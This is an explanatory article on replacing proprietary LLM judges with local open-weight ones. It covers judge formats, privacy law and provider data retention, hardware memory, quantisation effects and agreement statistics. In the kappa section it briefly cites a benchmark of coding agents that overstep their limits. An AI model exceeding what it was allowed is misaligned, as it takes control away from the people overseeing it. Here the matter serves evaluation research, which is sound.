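# Open-weight language models as in-house evaluation judges: how closely they match proprietary judges at different sizes

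## What a language-model judge does and why one might replace it

An LLM judge is a large language model that follows written instructions to grade another AI system's output or choose between two outputs. Organisations use these judges because people take a long time to read thousands of chatbot replies, and older automatic metrics grade free text badly. Those metrics count the words a reply shares with a reference answer, and a good reply may share very few. The usual judge is a proprietary model that its maker runs, so organisations must send every output they want graded to that company's servers. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, could do the grading in-house instead. How well it would do depends on the task, the model's size and what counts as a good verdict.

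Suppose a company runs an AI support agent on its phone line and wants to know how often the agent calls the right tool, meaning a function that does something like look up an order or search for a hotel. Nobody has labelled the conversations with the correct calls, and the company isn't allowed to send them to an outside provider because they contain customers' names and bookings. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested judges for this kind of situation at Dialpad, which sells phone and contact-centre software. They used conversations from a public benchmark with known answers, so they could compare judging with and without those answers.

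### What goes in and what comes out

Under their short judge prompt, the agent is correct if it picked the right tool from the list, or if it recognised that no tool fitted and called none. The prompt then includes the conversation, the list of tools and the agent's response. The judge must reply with a single character, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The pass rate, the share of items that the judge marks as acceptable, is the average of these scores over a few thousand conversations.

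The two criteria cover only the choice of tool, not whether the agent filled in the right city or date, so a judge that applied them literally could pass a hotel search in the wrong town. Some apparent judge errors are therefore gaps in the judge's instructions. The company can close these gaps in an afternoon by rewriting the prompt. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying the behaviour of judges, contrasts prompted judges, which take their criteria from the prompt, with reward models, which are trained to output a score and get their criteria from the training data.

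*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) divides judging into three steps. A template turns the item into a prompt, the model generates text up to a fixed number of tokens (word fragments), and a small program extracts the verdict from that text. The last step can fail. With a limit of ten tokens, a Llama model with one billion parameters produced a readable verdict 94% of the time, while every larger model tested this way did so more than 99.9% of the time. A higher limit, 8,192 tokens in the paper's experiments, leaves room for the judge to reason before giving a verdict.

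The simplest format is pass or fail. A judge can also give a numerical score. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written out before the number. Scores carry more information than a pass or fail, but they make it harder to change judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) warns that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative preferences when the judge model changes.

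Pairwise judging avoids the problem of scale by asking which of two outputs is better. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing 5 systems takes 10 pairings and comparing 20 takes 190. The order of the two outputs can also sway the result, which is called position bias. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won twice, which doubles the number of judgments.

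A checklist instead splits one large judgement into many small ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes one system that breaks a clinical text into separate claims, then labels each as supported by the patient's record, contradicted by it or not found there. The support company could similarly ask separate questions about the tool, the city and the dates.

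A model that does well in one format may do poorly in another. Of the sixteen small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, Microsoft's Phi-4 ranked first at correct-or-incorrect verdicts but ninth at rating conversations from 1 to 5.

### With and without a reference answer

Any of these formats can include a reference answer, a correct or exemplary solution that the judge reads alongside the output. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam cases, three open-weight models grade each essay against a reference solution, and the essay's final score is the median of the three. Reference-free judging leaves the solution out. The support company has to judge this way because nobody has written down the right tool calls.

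Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out what a correct output would be, and even strong models make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, presenting the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to reason step by step cut that to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. GPT-4 could solve some of the same problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. GPT-4 is an old model, but references still help the open-weight judges in more recent work. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of eleven such judges, measured against human labels, rose from 67.8% to 73.6% when they scored outputs with a reference.

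A reference can also make a judge too strict. In one conversation that Laskar and colleagues used, a customer asks about the capital of Jamaica and the agent correctly replies that it is Kingston, but the reference answer was a call to a document-search tool. Both of their closed judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the response wrong with the reference and right without it. Across the three agents they compared in this way, scores were consistently higher without the reference. So a company that moves from a labelled test set to unlabelled live conversations should expect its pass rate to rise even if the agent has not improved.

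### Open-weight, closed and local judges

A closed judge is a model whose developer does not release its weights, the numbers produced by training. Customers normally use it through an API, an interface for sending requests to the developer's servers. The developer of an open-weight judge publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative's definition also asks for the data recipe, which none of sixteen notable open releases included, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). This hardly matters for grading, because the company needs only to run the model, not rebuild it.

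Where the model runs does matter. Many providers rent out open-weight models over an API, and Laddha and colleagues used two large ones this way. A customer transcript sent to such a service leaves the organisation, just as one sent to OpenAI does. Only a local judge, meaning an open-weight judge running on hardware that the organisation controls, solves the support company's problem.

A model's parameter count is the number of weights it has, usually given in billions (B). The small judges in *SLMJURY* range from 0.6B to 14B. The count is a rough guide to a model's ability and a fairly good guide to how much memory it needs. Makers of closed models generally don't disclose it, so a curve of agreement against size can only use the size of the open-weight judge.

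Many recent models need two parameter counts to describe their size. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameter count largely determines how much memory it needs, and its active parameter count, the number used for each token, determines how much computation each token takes. Model names often include both counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the three judges in *GPBam*, has 35B total parameters and 3B active ones, so it needs the memory of a 35B model but does roughly the arithmetic of a 3B one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Results for a mixture-of-experts judge therefore aren't directly comparable with results for an ordinary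 model of the same total size.

### How closed judges became the default

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues popularised the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The open models of that year were much weaker, so GPT-4 became the obvious choice. OpenAI models remained common judges after the gap had narrowed. In Li and colleagues' review of 134 healthcare studies, which runs to February 2026, 67% of the studies used OpenAI models as judges, and the most common single judge was GPT-4o, released in 2024.

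The gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models has since narrowed to months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading models of early December 2026 on one capability index. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. The index measures general capability, and judging is a narrower skill. Few companies could run Kimi themselves. On a different index, Mozilla found in September that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three below.

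The most pressing reason to replace a closed judge is to keep customer data in-house. Li and colleagues mention on-premises judges for cases where health information isn't allowed to go to an outside API. Laddha and colleagues add that providers change model versions without notice. With a closed judge, a drop in a pass rate tracked over time may therefore mean that the agent got worse or that the judge changed, whereas downloaded weights stay the same.

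They also give cost as a reason, but it is a weaker one than it first appears. They write the bill for a closed judge as N × (αB_in + βB), where N is the number of outputs, B_in and B are the lengths of the prompt and the reply in tokens, and α and β are the prices per input and output token. If the verdict is a single character, the reply adds almost nothing to the bill. At $2.50 per million input tokens, the list price of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in April 2026, grading 100,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens each would cost about $750, which is unlikely to justify buying a server. Cost is a stronger reason if the judge writes out long reasoning, or if it grades millions of outputs while another model trains.

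### Three different questions

Suppose the support company installs a local judge and wants to evaluate it. The company could check whether the local judge agrees with the closed one it replaces, whether it agrees with people, or whether its verdicts are correct. Studies of open-weight judges tend to address one of these questions, and readers can easily mistake the result for an answer to another.

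A second conversation from Laskar and colleagues shows that the questions can have different answers. A customer asks for a hotel in Portland, and the agent asks for the dates of the stay and any preferences. The benchmark's label calls for an immediate hotel search with Portland as the location. Without access to that label, GPT-5 judged the response incorrect and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it correct. The human annotators, two language-technology experts from the research team, also judged it correct.

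If the local judge returns a 0, it agrees with GPT-5 and the benchmark's label but disagrees with Gemini and the people. If it returns a 1, all of these results are reversed. Either way, its agreement with "the closed judge" depends on which one the company had been using. The label is also debatable, since asking for dates first seems like sensible service. Unlike in arithmetic, where there is a fact about which answer is right, "right" in customer support often means whatever the person who wrote the label had in mind.

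How often a local judge agrees with a closed judge can differ widely from how often it is right. Say a closed judge is right on 85% of pass-or-fail items, and a local judge agrees with it on 85% of the items. Wherever the two differ, exactly one is right. With the same 85% agreement, the local judge could be right on only 70% of items if every disagreement falls on an item the closed judge got right, or on 100% if every disagreement falls on an item the closed judge got wrong.

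A judge can also agree closely with people but be much less reliable at identifying correct answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two answers human experts preferred, and on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Its raw agreement with the labels, the share of matching verdicts, fell from 84% to 66%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 83% and 85%. Because the two models score almost the same on human preference, a company that tested only for that might well have picked Llama, which is much worse at spotting a wrong answer.

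Closed judges are no safer in this respect. GPT-4o, the preferred judge in the healthcare studies, fell from eighth place to eighteenth and scored 67% on JudgeBench. A local judge that gave all the same verdicts would also have scored 67%, so gpt-oss-120b had to disagree with GPT-4o on some of them to score 85%.

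## What running the judge in-house protects and requires

How good a local judge has to be depends on the alternative. If a closed judge is allowed but awkward to arrange, a local one has to be nearly as good to be worth the trouble. If customers' contracts rule out closed judges, the alternatives are human graders or no grading at all, so a weaker local judge may still be useful.

### What one judge call sends out

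To have a closed judge score the agent's response to the hotel request from Portland, the company has to send it the conversation, including any name, phone number or travel dates the customer gave. If the agent looked up the customer's account, the conversation also contains the retrieved records. It includes the arguments of the agent's tool calls (the values passed to each function) as well, which might include a booking reference or a date of birth. Every prompt also contains the list of tools, which gives a fair picture of the company's internal systems.

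The judge's output can also reveal private information. A single-digit score reveals little, but a written explanation may mention that the agent failed to move a customer's chemotherapy appointment. The provider's servers generate that explanation and may store it. OpenAI states in its API documentation that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are automatic checks for misuse.

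An open-weight judge rented from an outside host exposes all of this just as a closed one does. Laddha and colleagues used outside hosts, and Norman and colleagues probably did too, since they list prices per million input tokens for their open-weight judges, from $0.15 for gpt-oss-120b to $1.20 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. This exposure does no harm when the questions come from public benchmarks. But a host may run a compressed copy of a model, in which case the company's own copy could give somewhat different verdicts.

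### What privacy law and contracts restrict

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A controller may send data to a processor only under a contract. In the British version, *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, that contract must require the processor to act "only on documented instructions from the controller", including on transfers abroad, unless domestic law requires otherwise.

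The support company is often a processor itself. If it answers the phone for a hotel chain, the chain is the controller, and Article 28 lets the support company use another processor only with the chain's written authorisation. Adding a closed judge could therefore mean notifying every business customer, and any of them may object.

More rules apply when the data leaves the EU (EUR-Lex, 2016). Article 45 allows transfers to countries whose protections the European Commission has judged adequate. Article 46 allows other transfers if the parties adopt safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contract clauses, and the people concerned keep enforceable rights and legal remedies.

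American providers that sign up to the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework can rely on an adequacy decision, but its future is uncertain. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts that the European Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, over American surveillance. The current one survived its first challenge in September 2025, and the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed the following month. The privacy group noyb raises a newer objection in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, which is that the Supreme Court has decided the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce the framework, can no longer be independent. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that officials from both governments see no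 threat in that ruling, but their confidence is weak evidence because they run the framework.

A company can avoid part of the problem by keeping the judge in Europe. OpenAI will process and store API requests there for approved customers, with a 10% surcharge on its newer models. Account and usage data may still leave the region, and OpenAI, as an American company, is still subject to American courts.

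The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, also works through contracts. A hospital may share patient information with a vendor working on its behalf, called a business associate, once the two have signed an agreement limiting what the vendor does with it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes such an agreement for its API. The agreement doesn't require immediate deletion, but it doesn't cover batch processing, the usual way to send large jobs. It also forbids patient information in JSON schemas, the templates that fix the format of a reply, because Anthropic caches them separately with weaker protection. A checklist judge could break this rule by accident if it turned each claim in a patient's notes into a field name. The agreement also excludes Anthropic's web console, where an engineer might well paste a transcript to test a judge prompt.

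Neither law bans closed judges outright. When a company can't use one, the reason is often a contract with its customers, which can be stricter than the law. For example, a bank might require that call recordings never leave its vendor's systems, which rules out sending them to a third party, whatever its retention terms. The vendor then can't compare a local judge with a closed one on real calls, so it has to use other data.

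### How long providers keep the text

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on API customers' data without permission, so the main remaining concern is storage. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law or a safety need requires it. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and replies out of those logs.

Zero retention depends on the endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests. OpenAI's ordinary chat endpoints qualify. Its endpoints for running evaluations and for batches would suit an evaluation team, but they keep data until the customer deletes it. A company that wants zero retention therefore has to send its 100,000 conversations through an ordinary chat endpoint and forgo the usual batch discount.

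Anthropic's zero-retention customers also can't use batch processing, which stores data for 29 days. For other customers, the published terms are slightly hard to reconcile. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that Anthropic deletes data within 30 days, while the developer documentation says that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except with certain models. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. Transcripts about fraud, threats or self-harm seem more likely than most to be flagged, and a support company would particularly want to grade those calls.

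The strongest models come with stricter terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic requires at least 30 days' data retention on every platform, because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for internal business use. Anthropic is also introducing a way for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

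OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar design. Automated systems check for misuse across related requests while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. OpenAI still reserves the right in its documentation to withdraw zero retention from particular models for particular customers, with written notice.

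These restrictions probably matter less for grading than for other uses, because a judge needn't be the newest model. Claude Opus 4.6, which isn't on Anthropic's list, scored 96% on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' tests. But zero retention only limits what the provider keeps. Its servers must process every conversation to grade it, so the rules on processors and transfers still apply.

### When a court overrides the retention period

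In 2025 a lawsuit showed that a court can override a 30-day retention limit. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its output logs as evidence. In January the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its logs and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

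According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered API customers without a zero-retention agreement and most ChatGPT plans, but not Enterprise and Edu. If a support company had an ordinary API account, its customers' conversations would have stayed on OpenAI's servers for months, whatever the company had told them.

The duty lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving output from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding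 Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing the company of deleting conversation logs.

OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the preserved data, so the practical harm to API customers may have been slight. The episode is a better argument for zero-retention agreements than for local judges, since OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers who had one. A court could also order the support company to preserve its own judge's logs if someone sued it, but the company would be a party to that case and would have decided beforehand how much to store.

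### Ways to keep a closed judge

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer closed models through their own clouds. Who handles the data depends on the product. Amazon is the processor for Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS. If the support company already stores its recordings with Amazon, a judge on Bedrock adds little exposure. For many companies, a judge hosted by the cloud provider that already stores their data is probably the most practical alternative to a local one.

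AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers some of the newest models on Bedrock only to customers who choose a setting called provider_data_share. Under this setting, Amazon retains data and shares it with the model's maker as the maker requires. AWS gives Claude Fable 5 as an example of a model that is blocked without it. Anthropic, however, says that retained data on Bedrock stays within the cloud provider's environment. A company with strict contracts would want that discrepancy settled in writing.

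A few vendors will install a closed model in the customer's own data centre. Google offers Gemini this way through Google Distributed Cloud, which can run without an internet connection. Transcripts judged on a disconnected machine stay in the data centre, though the vendor's staff still need access for maintenance and the licence may require usage reports. The customer also depends on the vendor for updates and loses the judge when the licence ends.

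Redaction removes identifying details from the text before it goes to an ordinary closed judge. Software can replace a caller's name with "CUSTOMER_1" throughout, so that the conversation still makes sense. This works well for checking whether the agent picked the right tool, since the judge doesn't need to know who wanted a hotel. It fails when the judge has to check the missing detail itself, such as whether the agent booked the right date. Automatic redaction also misses some identifiers, especially in phone transcripts, where callers spell out names letter by letter. A conversation can also identify someone without naming them, for example if only one guest complained about a broken lift on a particular night.

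A company can also send a proprietary judge extracted facts instead of whole documents. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, graded long professional texts in two stages. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, first extracted the parts of an answer relevant to each item on an expert's checklist. GPT-4o then compared each extract with its counterpart from a reference answer. The files behind their legal summaries average 113,745 tokens and the reference summaries 1,778, so GPT-4o received only a small part of each case. Ruan and colleagues split the work to save money, but the split would also protect privacy if the first stage ran in-house. A diagnosis or a plaintiff's claim could still reach the provider, because the checklists cover such facts.

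A model has to read plain text to grade it, and confidential computing keeps the server's operator from reading that text too. The chip encrypts its working memory and holds the keys itself. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a signed statement from the chip about which program is running. Recent Nvidia data-centre processors support this.

The customer still has to trust the chip maker and the program. If the program writes prompts to an outside log, the encryption doesn't protect them, and a closed provider is unlikely to let customers read its code. The size and timing of messages also remain visible, and researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted keys. Customer-held keys for stored text, which OpenAI is developing, protect less because they don't protect the text while the judge is grading it.

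### Risks that remain with a local judge

Running the judge in-house keeps conversations away from an outside provider, but the company's own staff and systems still handle them. Evaluation tends to copy a conversation into the judge's prompt, the judge's written reasons, and the spreadsheet where someone reviews odd verdicts. An engineer without access to the booking database may be able to browse all of these copies. They need the same access limits and deletion dates as the original recordings, and if a customer asks the company to erase their data, the company must erase the copies too.

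The software used to run a downloaded model can send data out, even though the weights themselves can't. The serving program may log requests, a crash report may include a prompt, and some evaluation tools send records of each call to their maker's cloud. Blocking outgoing connections from the judge's server stops most of these leaks. The server's location also matters, because a European company that puts its judge in an American subsidiary's data centre still has to meet the transfer rules.

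Fine-tuning, which means training the judge further on the company's own examples, adds a less obvious risk. Language models memorise some of their training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2021) recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A judge trained to answer 1 or 0 reveals little of its training text in normal use, but anyone who has its weights can prompt it to produce other output. The company should therefore guard the weights as closely as the transcripts. If it trains one judge on several clients' calls, it can't easily remove one client's data later. If it instead trains a small add-on file of weights for each client, it can delete that client's file and keep the base model.

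### Memory and hardware

The memory a model's weights occupy, in gigabytes, is its parameter count in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits, commonly four, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

| Model size | Weights at 16-bit | Typical hardware | Weights at 4-bit | Typical hardware |
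|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | one 24 GB card | 4 GB | one 8 GB card |
| 32B | 64 GB | one 80 GB card | 16 GB | one 24 GB card |
| 120B | 240 GB | four 80 GB cards | 60 GB | one 80 GB card |

Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because they also store scaling factors for groups of weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, the size is calculated from the total parameter count. Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up about 1,400 GB at 4-bit, which would require eighteen 80 GB cards, not counting the memory needed to process text.

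Each conversation also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it reads. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and for each token, every layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. The total is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or about 0.4 GB for a conversation of 3,000 tokens. A 24 GB card that holds the 16-bit weights has 8 GB left, enough for about twenty such conversations at once. An average legal file from Ruan and colleagues would need 15 GB, which fits on that card only if the company quantises the weights.

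An in-house judge is usually fast enough if its verdict is a single character. Reading a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so an 8B judge needs about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations to read 100,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens each. A data-centre card that sustains 200 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, would finish in under seven hours. A 32B judge would take a little over a day on the same card. Judging takes much longer if the model also writes out its reasoning, because it generates its reply one token at a time.

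### What quantisation does to verdicts

Rounding the weights slightly shifts the probability that the judge gives to each verdict. A small shift won't change the verdict if the full-precision judge puts 95% on "correct", but it can if the judge puts 52% there. Flips therefore tend to fall on borderline items. Because they go both ways, they can cancel out in the pass rate. If 40 of 1,000 verdicts move from pass to fail and another 40 move from fail to pass, 8% of the verdicts have changed but the pass rate hasn't. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) found this pattern on general benchmarks, where compressed models scored about as well as the originals but got different questions right.

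How much the flips matter depends on what the company does with the verdicts. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that flipped verdicts between texts of nearly equal quality barely change a ranking, because such comparisons carry little information about the order. A company that ranks several agents can probably tolerate these flips, but one that uses single verdicts to decide which customers to call back has more reason to worry.

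A model with low-precision weights can still judge well. OpenAI publishes most of gpt-oss-120b's weights at about four bits, and this model scored 85% on JudgeBench, ahead of the closed GPT-5.4 at 81%. However, OpenAI trained it with the rounding in place, which gave it a chance to adapt. Rounding a 16-bit model's weights after training can do more damage, and how much depends on the model and the method.

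The table also shows that an 8B judge at 16-bit and a 32B judge at 4-bit both need 16 GB, so many companies will have to choose between them. The larger, compressed model usually scores higher on general benchmarks. For grading, the company should run both on the same few hundred labelled items and count how many individual verdicts change, as well as comparing pass rates.

### Keeping the judge fixed

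A company can avoid silent updates to some closed judges by using a dated snapshot. OpenAI sells these, and its current list still includes a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. The protection lasts until OpenAI retires the snapshot, whereas a company that downloads a model's weights can decide for itself when to stop using them.

The verdicts depend on more than the weights, so the company also has to record the quantised file it used, the serving software, the judge prompt and the sampling settings. Temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, has a large effect. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature one. Even at temperature zero, some serving software gives slightly different results depending on how many requests it handles at once.

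A fixed judge also repeats its mistakes. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges and had the worst position bias of all 21. A consistent error distorts a trend little, because it affects each month's pass rate about equally as long as the mix of calls stays similar. It does more harm when the company replaces the judge, because the new one will make different errors. The company can measure how much of the change in the pass rate comes from the switch by regrading a stored sample of old conversations with both judges, but only if it still has the old weights.

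## How agreement between judges is measured

A company can compare a new judge with its old one by having both grade the same stored conversations. Several measures summarize the agreement between their verdicts as a single number, and the same two judges can look nearly identical on one measure but show mediocre agreement on another.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. Suppose the support company runs a closed judge and a local judge over 1,000 conversations, with these results:

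| | Local judge passes | Local judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed judge passes | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Closed judge fails | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judges agree on 940 conversations, or 94%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If two judges each passed 90% of items at random, both would pass the same item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of items.

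Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two judges above, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. If each judge had passed only half the conversations, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 94% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

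A one-line program that always returns "pass" would match the closed judge on the 900 conversations that the closed judge passed. Its raw agreement would be 90%, only four points below the local judge's, but its chance agreement would also be 90%, so its kappa would be 0. The company can calculate this baseline from the closed judge's pass rate alone, and a raw agreement figure means little without it. At this pass rate, a local judge with 80% agreement would score ten points below the program, but it could still be more useful because the program will never find a bad call.

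Judge models sometimes match human ratings less often than a baseline that gives fixed scores without reading the replies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges with human ratings of chatbot replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset. The baseline matched 60% of the human ratings, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched 55% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched 39%.

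The worked example resembles a real case. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b check whether chatbot replies met criteria such as keeping to a persona. Each pair of judges agreed on 93% to 94% of the items. About 90% of items passed, so chance agreement was about 85%, and kappa was between 0.53 and 0.64.

### When failures are rare

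Kappa becomes hard to interpret when almost everything passes. Suppose each judge fails 10 of the 1,000 conversations, with no overlap. They agree on 98% of the conversations, but chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds that rarely occurred.

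Researchers disagree about what a low kappa means when raw agreement is high. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* treats it largely as an artefact, a paradox that *AdversaBench* (2026) credits to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. By contrast, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) concludes from the low kappa in one of its categories that three language models didn't agree on which answers deserved a "true", although they marked nearly every answer "false".

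The literal reading is closer to what the support company needs to know, since two judges that flag ten calls each with no overlap haven't agreed on a single bad call. But ten calls is a small sample, and kappa would have been about 0.5 if five of them had overlapped. It is safest to publish the four counts in the table, from which readers can calculate both raw agreement and kappa. If the counts aren't published, the two measures should be reported together, as they are in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). That paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two judges.

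If the company has correct labels, it can use a better measure than kappa. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges tested on 1,000 items, 83 of which broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless items. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher accuracy than A (90% vs. 85%), and its kappa, calculated from these counts, is also higher (0.42 vs. 0.38), even though B missed 36 violations and A missed 20.

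Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless items passed. A scores 81% on this measure and B scores 75%, while a judge that passes everything scores 50% however rare violations are. Their argument is sound for their purpose, which is choosing judges to compare violation rates between models. A company that pays someone to review every flagged call might still prefer B, because it flags 116 calls while A flags 196.

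### Measures for scores

Exact agreement works badly for scores from 1 to 10, because it treats a 7 against an 8 as no better than a 7 against a 1. Suppose a closed judge gives five conversations the scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the company tries two local judges:

| | First local judge | Second local judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5, 4, 7, 6, 8 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.0 | 0.6 |
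| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Signed bias | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the scores. Rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tau is the share of pairs of items that both judges put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two judges' scores. Signed bias is the average gap with its sign kept, so gaps in opposite directions cancel.

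The right measure depends on what the company does with the scores. If it only wants to find the worst fifty calls of the week, it needs only their order, so rank correlation is enough. If it reports an average score to clients, or sends every call below 6 to a supervisor, signed bias matters more. If someone will act on individual scores, the company should check mean absolute error. The company can correct the first local judge's error by adding one point to every score, but no constant adjustment would correct the second's.

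A new judge can have a large bias even when it comes from the same company as the old one. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes 209 recorded sessions that several Gemini models scored on a five-point scale. On audio clarity, people and Gemini 2.5 Flash both averaged between 4 and 5, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 2.81. Only 35% of the newer model's clarity scores were within one point of the human scores.

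A correlation can't show whether one judge scores consistently higher or lower than another. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) chose the open-weight Qwen3-32B as its judge partly because its scores had a correlation of 0.878 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. This is a good reason to trust Qwen's ordering, but Qwen could still score everything a point lower. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) reports both score differences and ordering. Its two judges, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, differed by 0.04 on average across 36 results and put the tested models in the same order every time. But each result summarises many conversations, so larger disagreements about single conversations may have cancelled out.

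For the same reason, judges' scores tend to correlate much more strongly across whole systems than across single items. Xu and colleagues' three judges agreed only moderately on individual items, but their rankings of 14 models had Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. The average pass rate was still seven points higher under the most lenient judge than under the strictest.

Weighted kappa is a compromise for scores on a short scale. Rao and Callison-Burch use the quadratic version, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Unlike a correlation, weighted kappa falls when one judge is consistently harsher than the other.

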